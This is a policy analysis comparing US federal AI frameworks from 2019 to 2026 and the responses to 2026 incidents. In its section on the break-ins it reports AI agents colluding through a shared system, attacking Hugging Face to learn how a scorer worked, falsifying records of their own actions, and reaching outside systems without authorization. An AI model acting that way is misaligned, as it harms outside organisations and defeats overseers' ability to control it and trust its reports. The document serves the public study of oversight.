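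Trump's other first-term order, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, covers the government's own use of AI. Its nine principles (Federal Register, 2020) require, among other things, that agencies' systems be accurate, understandable to experts and regularly monitored. Each civilian agency must list its uses of AI every year, publish the list as far as it can, and fix or retire any system that violates the principles. The order excludes defense and intelligence, so it would affect developers only when they sell to civilian agencies.

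The list of uses has stayed in place through two changes of president. Biden's 2023 order expanded it, and the Office of Management and Budget kept it in 2025 when it rewrote Biden's rules for agencies.

### Biden's voluntary frameworks

Biden's White House began with the rights of people affected by AI. The five principles in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* are that systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect personal data, and that people should know when an automated system is making decisions about them and be able to reach a human being. The National Law Review dates it to October 4, 2022, and describes it as non-binding.

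The Blueprint applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, even a basic scoring formula used to reject tenants. The Blueprint also recommends testing before deployment, with "the possibility of not deploying the system" as one outcome, and publishing independent evaluations where possible. Although it was not binding, this approach is much closer to the precaution Vought had warned against.

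NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework followed on January 26, 2023. Morrison Foerster's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that Congress had required the framework in a 2020 statute, so it was not purely a Biden project. The framework divides risk management into four functions. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model would decide who is responsible for it ("govern"), work out where it will be used and whom it could harm ("map"), test it ("measure"), and act on the results ("manage").

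The government soon took steps toward making the framework compulsory. Nine months later, Biden's order directed Homeland Security to build it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then directed White House officials to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof" (Federal Register, 2023). Trump revoked the order before any general mandate appeared. Still, this is the best precedent for David Sacks's warning that a later government could easily make a voluntary process compulsory, and in this case the first steps came under the same president.

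In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for biological, cybersecurity and other risks. They also promised to protect unreleased weights, let outsiders report flaws, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Like the reported "state of the art" wording in the 2026 voluntary framework, this standard is loosely defined and shifts as models improve.

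The companies didn't promise to give the government a model. There was also no penalty for backing out, though the FTC might have treated a broken public promise as deception.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, compared with three for Trump's. Most of Biden's order instructs agencies. The part that bound companies, section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for the national defense. No court decided whether the act covered section 4.2's requirements. Trump's 2026 order avoids naming a statute that would let him give orders to developers.

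The order's central term is "dual-use foundation model". The definition, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces in full, covers a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with such capabilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards to prevent their use.

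A company building such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- any training under way or planned, and how it was protecting that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The provision didn't expressly require them to run any tests, so a careless developer could have had less to report than a careful one.

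The definition depends on what a model can do, which a company may not know until it has trained and tested the model. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear how the government would decide which models qualified. To get around this, Biden's officials applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, because biological models are usually much smaller.

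The general threshold was high for its time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold. The biological threshold was easier to reach. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale said it had trained its protein model ESM3 with just over 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on numerical precision. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

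### The rest of the 2023 order

Some of the 2026 order's cybersecurity tasks have direct predecessors. In his 2023 order, Biden gave the Pentagon and Homeland Security 180 days to complete pilot projects using AI, "such as large-language models", to find and fix flaws in government software. He also told the Treasury to publish advice for banks on AI-related cyber risks, and Homeland Security to set up a program to investigate the theft of AI-related intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service also notes similarities between some tasks in the two orders. In 2023, however, officials were preparing for a danger they expected, while by June 2026 a model had found thousands of serious flaws.

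Outside cybersecurity, the two orders have much less in common. Biden had the government draw up rules for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice if someone ordered part of a dangerous virus. He made federal research funding conditional on using suppliers that followed those rules. He also ordered a public consultation on open-weight models.

On civil rights, the attorney general had to coordinate the enforcement of existing discrimination laws and report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department had to do the same for tenant screening. A tenant wrongly rejected by an algorithm gained no new right to sue, but could have expected the government to explain how the Fair Housing Act applied.

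The labor section called for studies of AI's effect on jobs and best practices for employers. It also required guidance confirming that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all hours worked. On privacy, the budget office had to examine the personal data that agencies buy from data brokers, and NIST had to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics while limiting what they reveal about any one person.

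The earlier order addressed almost all of this to officials, and it could only encourage independent regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission to act. The 2026 order contains nothing on discrimination, jobs or personal privacy.

### One model under three frameworks

Suppose an American company is building a closed model that will turn out to be very good at hacking. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. If the model has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 50 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

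Under the 2019–2020 guidance, the company would have had no duties specific to AI, and the government might not have learned that the model could hack. The company could have followed voluntary standards or asked an agency to waive a rule that got in its way. If it wanted to sell the model to a civilian agency, that agency would have had to check the model against the nine principles.

Under the 2023 order, the company had to report before it finished training, because it planned to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It had to describe how it was protecting the model's weights. If its testers found that the model could write working exploits, it had to report that too, along with any fixes. Willful refusal to answer was a crime under the Defense Production Act, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. But the order set no minimum test score and no waiting period,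 so the company could release the model the day after reporting alarming results. Any further steps, such as letting government experts try the model, were voluntary.

Under the 2026 order, the company doesn't have to tell anyone that the model exists. It can ask whether the model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners. It can also stop at any point, even after the NSA's director has decided that the model is covered. Officials may have other ways to respond, as the June letter to Anthropic showed, but those come from export law and would have been available under any of the three frameworks.

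### The same skill with less computing power

Suppose a rival matches the model's hacking ability with only 200 billion parameters, using better data but the same number of tokens, 50 trillion. Training would take 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Nothing changes under the 2019–2020 guidance, which has no threshold. Under the 2023 order, the rival avoids the reporting duty, although its model fits the definition exactly. It could probably also avoid reporting its computers, because a cluster half the reportable size, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would finish the training in about 35 days. Under the 2026 order, the two models are in the same position, because the NSA's benchmark measures hacking skill regardless of how the model acquired it.

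The 2023 threshold would also have covered some models that the 2026 threshold does not. A video generator trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have triggered the 2023 duty even if it couldn't write code, as would a biological model trained with 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

### Which threshold works better?

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer has to pay for its computing and so knows roughly how many operations it will use before it starts. Nobody has to run a test or argue about the result. The government also hears about the model at the planning stage, so the reporting duty, unlike the 2026 order's access window, covers models that a company uses internally and never releases.

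A threshold based on computing power goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued through the 31 months between the two orders, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in October 2023 would have taken about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in June 2026. The V3 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. By a rough estimate, training it took only about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Distillation makes the problem worse, since a small model can learn from a large one's answers without repeating its training. The Commerce Department could have updated the threshold, but lowering it would have covered many harmless models as well.

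Researchers disagreed about how serious this was. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between computing power and risk was too uncertain and changeable to build policy on. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied in effect that compute should only be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Their argument can be used to defend the 2023 order, which used compute to decide who had to report and then required test results from them.

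A capability threshold is based on what officials are worried about, and it doesn't loosen as training becomes more efficient. But someone has to test the model, so it must already exist and the government must have access to it. The result also depends on how thoroughly the testers search. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Mythos took a thousand runs, and a tester who stopped after ten might have found nothing and scored the model as safe. If the threshold is secret, developers also can't work out in advance whether their models will meet it.

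A rule could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to report any training run above a certain size and having the government test the models that looked dangerous. Neither president did both. Biden's order relied on companies' own tests, and Trump's gives the government no way to find a model whose developer doesn't report it. Biden's reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations survives in California's 2025 transparency act, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup>.

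| | 2020 budget office guidance | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agency considers regulating a use of AI | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations (10<sup>23</sup> for mainly biological data), or a very large cluster | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Duty on developers | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None; they may offer up to 30 days of access |
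| Risks covered | Specific harms from particular uses | Weapons, hacking and loss of control; elsewhere in the order, discrimination, jobs and privacy | Hacking |
| Lead agency | Budget office, then each regulator | Commerce Department for the reports | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director sets the threshold |
| Transparency | Public comment and published agency plans | Public threshold, confidential reports | Classified benchmark and threshold, unpublished framework |
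| Enforcement against developers | None | Criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act | None in the order |

The 2026 order does worse on transparency than even Trump's earlier policy. Vought told agencies to give the public "ample opportunities" to take part in rulemaking and encouraged them to publicize voluntary frameworks. He also warned agencies working with the private sector on standards not to help established companies entrench themselves. His exception for national security fits the secret benchmark better than the unclassified framework.

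### Continuity or a turn toward oversight?

The Congressional Research Service concludes that the 2026 order "broadly appears to continue" the federal approach to AI, which has relied largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing powers. But *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI and "a notable departure" from its earlier deregulation. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, also saw a fundamental shift.

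The disagreement is partly about the starting point. The Congressional Research Service compares the order with federal policy in general, while Arnold & Porter compares it with what the Trump administration had done since January 2025. In those first months, Trump had revoked Biden's order and told his advisers to review agency actions taken under it for obstacles to American dominance in AI. After that, almost any government testing of models would have looked like a change in policy.

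The 2023 order required reports on training that hadn't yet begun, and NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to models before release. Arnold & Porter therefore goes too far in presenting Executive Order 14409 as the first time the government has entered the development process before a model reaches the public. Cameron describes Biden's push for safety as voluntary too, which is true of most of it but not of the reporting requirement.

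Arnold & Porter's argument is stronger on who tests the models and how. In 2023 a company tested its own model and sent the results to the Commerce Department. Under the 2026 order, an intelligence agency sets the standard, and officials can run the model themselves and help choose who gets it first. The firm also observes that these central features remained after the cut from 90 days to 30. None of the seven earlier frameworks gave the government such a direct part in a release.

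The 2026 order continues earlier federal policy in its legal force, which resembles that of Trump's first-term guidance and the NIST framework. The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order is the exception. The Congressional Research Service also sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security. "Narrowing" might be a better word than "shift", because the 2023 order already covered hacking and the protection of model weights, and the 2026 order keeps those concerns but omits the others.

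The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models to sensors, lasers and other goods with both civilian and military uses, which more than 40 countries control under the Wassenaar Arrangement. This comparison is a weaker fit for the Service's view that the order continues earlier policy, because governments control those goods mainly by requiring export licenses, an approach closer to the Commerce Department's letter of June 12 than to the order.

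The importance of the lost reporting duty depends on the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI were already showing their models to the government, and officials can now learn more from such companies than they would have from a written report. In 2023, a company that wanted to avoid attention would still have had to disclose a training run above the threshold. Now the government may not learn of such a company's model until its public release.

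## Did the preference for voluntary agreement last after June 2026?

Trump kept his preference for voluntary agreement through the fall of 2026, although AI agents at several companies had broken into outside systems during tests. His main response, an accord with six companies, created no legal duties. Members of Congress proposed binding rules, but there is no sign that either chamber had passed any of them by early December. Binding demands on AI companies came from the Federal Trade Commission and the state of California, which relied on existing law.

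### The break-ins

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, running commands and deciding what to try next. In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The most detailed outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

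Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible because the flaw didn't allow an attack. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some noticed traces of others in a shared system and turned it into a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

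The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of setting up the board. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how each agent got its answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

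Other companies had similar problems. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta has also disclosed testing incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a late-September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

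### Could the order's review have caught them?

These incidents began in the companies' own tests. The order's review also happens before release, and officials could probably have learned from it that the models were good at hacking, but it was much less likely to stop the models from hacking without permission.

The order's benchmark measures what a model can do, but the trouble in July came from actions that agents took without being asked. Testers can look for such behavior too. The UK AI Security Institute did, and it recorded unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An American review that included similar tests might have produced a warning.

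GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in OpenAI's July experiments. CAISI had already tested GPT-5.6 when the main message board appeared on July 8. The voluntary framework didn't exist yet, so the episode was not a fair trial of it. But the episode shows that testing a model doesn't secure the environment in which its developer later runs it. The order's security rules protect the copy that the government handles, not the developer's own laboratory.

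The experiments also included an internal model that METR describes only as highly persistent. The order's review isn't designed for models that a developer keeps for its own use.

An earlier warning might have helped more than a test. If OpenAI had told officials about the notes its agents began leaving one another in early May, and the officials had alerted other developers, Anthropic and Meta could have checked their own test environments sooner. The framework has no public process for such reports. Even a legal duty to report would have helped only once someone at OpenAI recognized what the notes meant.

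### The accord of September 29

Trump and the company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing on the voluntary framework, did not sign.

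The text fits on one page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- monitoring of what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
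- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord is broader than Executive Order 14409. It applies during training, so it covers models that a company never releases, and it isn't limited to hacking. But it gives the government much less to do. If agents at one of these companies organized another attack, the monitoring should detect it, the internal team and the auditor should find out why the controls failed, and the board committee should hear about it. None of the four layers involves telling the government, the public or the victim.

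The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Carter reported that Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force within days. It is unclear whether this was the board he had in mind.

Basu calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation and points out that it leaves room for later laws or regulations. The signatories read it differently from some of Trump's advisers. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which sounds more as if he considers the matter settled.

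Much depends on how independent the auditors are. METR's work at OpenAI gives some idea of what to expect, though METR investigated one incident and did not audit the company's controls. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the researchers back twice when they needed more. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but took no payment, and it published unflattering findings.

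OpenAI also decided which dates the researchers could study, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says it flagged every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. An auditor under the accord would have the same worry, because the company would presumably choose the auditor and could replace it.

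METR has since called for independent investigations into causes, according to The Decoder. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. The accord's third layer could include such investigations, but the reported terms don't require them.

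### The order renaming AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on the same day. Agencies must now call AI "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term, according to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The order instead uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so "super intelligence" in federal usage includes email spam filters.

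The order puts no duty on developers, but it could affect which of them a later law covers. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence", including possible changes to the current definition of AI. If Congress later required audits for "super intelligence" and used the order's definition, the maker of a spam filter would need an audit too, while a narrow definition might leave out some of the most capable models.

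Wiley Rein expects the draft to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the United Nations Security Council. Kratsios argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, and pointed to American work on testing models, coordinating cyber defense and prosecuting harmful uses. This work is close to the themes of the June order. The renaming could eventually change the scope of federal AI law, but so far it is not a sign of a move toward stricter rules.

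### Proposals in Congress

Two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

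Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the combination, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On July 23, ten days after the period METR studied, Obernolte introduced part of the plan as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements, which vary with the size of the developer. Companies would have to publish model cards (short descriptions of what a model can do and how they tested it), manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents.

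The FRONTIER Act is the bill most relevant to the summer's events, because it would turn audits and incident reports into legal duties. It may also be the easiest for the White House to accept. Its sponsors want to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, a goal Trump has pursued since 2025. A senior OpenAI executive endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

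| Proposal | Main requirement | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Audits twice a year; three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Draft released June 4 |
| House reporting bill | Developers report their models' dangerous capabilities | Introduced June 25 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Model cards, independent audits and incident reports | Introduced July 23; not on the House floor by September 17 |
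| AI Emergency Button Act | A "kill switch" for AI | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | A ban on superintelligence | No vote scheduled by September 15 |

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the reporting bill in the table. The bill is the narrowest of the five and would restore something like the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order.

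News reports call the AI Emergency Button Act the AI "kill switch" bill, after the term for a way to shut a system down quickly in an emergency. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This procedure skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, as Touchberry (2026) reports in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. The defeat therefore doesn't show how most senators would have voted.

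About two weeks later, a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. But the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, negotiators from both parties had been working on a safety bill, but their talks had stalled by the morning of the accord (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). It was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

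The public seemed worried enough to support some action. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The companies had promised Trump independent audits by the end of that month. This promise could make an audit law easier to pass, since the law would require little more of the largest developers than they had already accepted. But the promise also gives reluctant senators a reason to wait and see whether it works.

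The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

The FTC used its existing authority to demand information from AI companies. In October CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it had begun that summer. The agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

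The inquiry is a clear exception to the government's reliance on cooperation, because the FTC can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, whereas a company can decline to sign an accord. It is less clearly a change of policy on regulation. The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which Trump never proposed to abolish and which applies to other businesses as much as to OpenAI.

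That power is hard to apply to the break-ins. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The direct victim in July was Hugging Face, not someone who had bought an OpenAI product. The FTC would probably have a stronger case if a company had overstated its safeguards to customers. The accord gives the FTC more promises to check, since a company that publicly commits to outside audits and then skips them may be deceiving people.

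If the FTC finds a violation, it usually issues an order that binds one company, often for 20 years. Such orders sometimes require regular assessments by outsiders, so the commission could require a single developer to undergo the kind of audits that Congress hasn't required of all developers. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. Less than a year earlier, the FTC had set aside its order against the writing tool Rytr as part of Trump's deregulation.

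California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI could answer that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organize themselves this way before, but California could cite the notes agents left in May and the report that executives had ignored internal warnings.

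The lawsuit could also reveal more than METR was able to publish. OpenAI chose what to show METR, but a court can order the company to hand over relevant records, some of which may become public at trial. A freeze on state AI laws, like the one in the Great American AI Act, might not stop such a suit if the state relied on older laws that apply to every business.

### How well did agreement work?

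The administration's best argument for agreement is speed. The accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, while the proposals in Congress were stuck. But officials can also act quickly without a company's consent. In June the Commerce Department had imposed a binding license requirement on Anthropic within hours.

The need for expertise is a weaker argument for keeping cooperation voluntary. The July records were so long and numerous that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Officials would have struggled to understand those records without OpenAI's help. That justifies involving the company and outside specialists, but not letting the company decide whether an investigation happens. The National Transportation Safety Board uses the manufacturer's engineers when it investigates a plane crash in the United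 States, without letting the manufacturer set the scope of the investigation.

Voluntary agreement has also been flexible. In June the administration was mostly worried about people who use AI to hack. By September the accord also covered models that hack on their own, and the companies can revise their standards whenever they meet. A statute built around the order's cyber threshold would have been slower to adapt, but one that required audits and incident reports, as the FRONTIER Act would, could cover both dangers without an amendment. The accord is also flexible partly because its wording is vague. An auditor would have trouble deciding what counts as accessing a system in "unintended ways" unless the company had written down what it intended.

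Critics of the voluntary approach object that developers have no general federal duty to report incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents over the summer, which weakens the objection somewhat. But nobody can tell whether other companies had incidents they didn't disclose. OpenAI also had less choice than it might seem, since Hugging Face could have gone public on its own. When an agent misbehaves only inside its developer's network, there may be no outside victim to report it.

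Critics are right that the order and the accord themselves impose no penalty on companies, but the FTC and the courts can act under general law. They usually act after the harm is done, and neither the FTC inquiry nor California's suit had produced a penalty by early December.

The critics are most persuasive on public scrutiny. Under the accord, audit reports go to company boards, and the White House was still withholding the voluntary framework in September. Outsiders know as much as they do about the July attack largely because OpenAI gave METR access and allowed it to publish.
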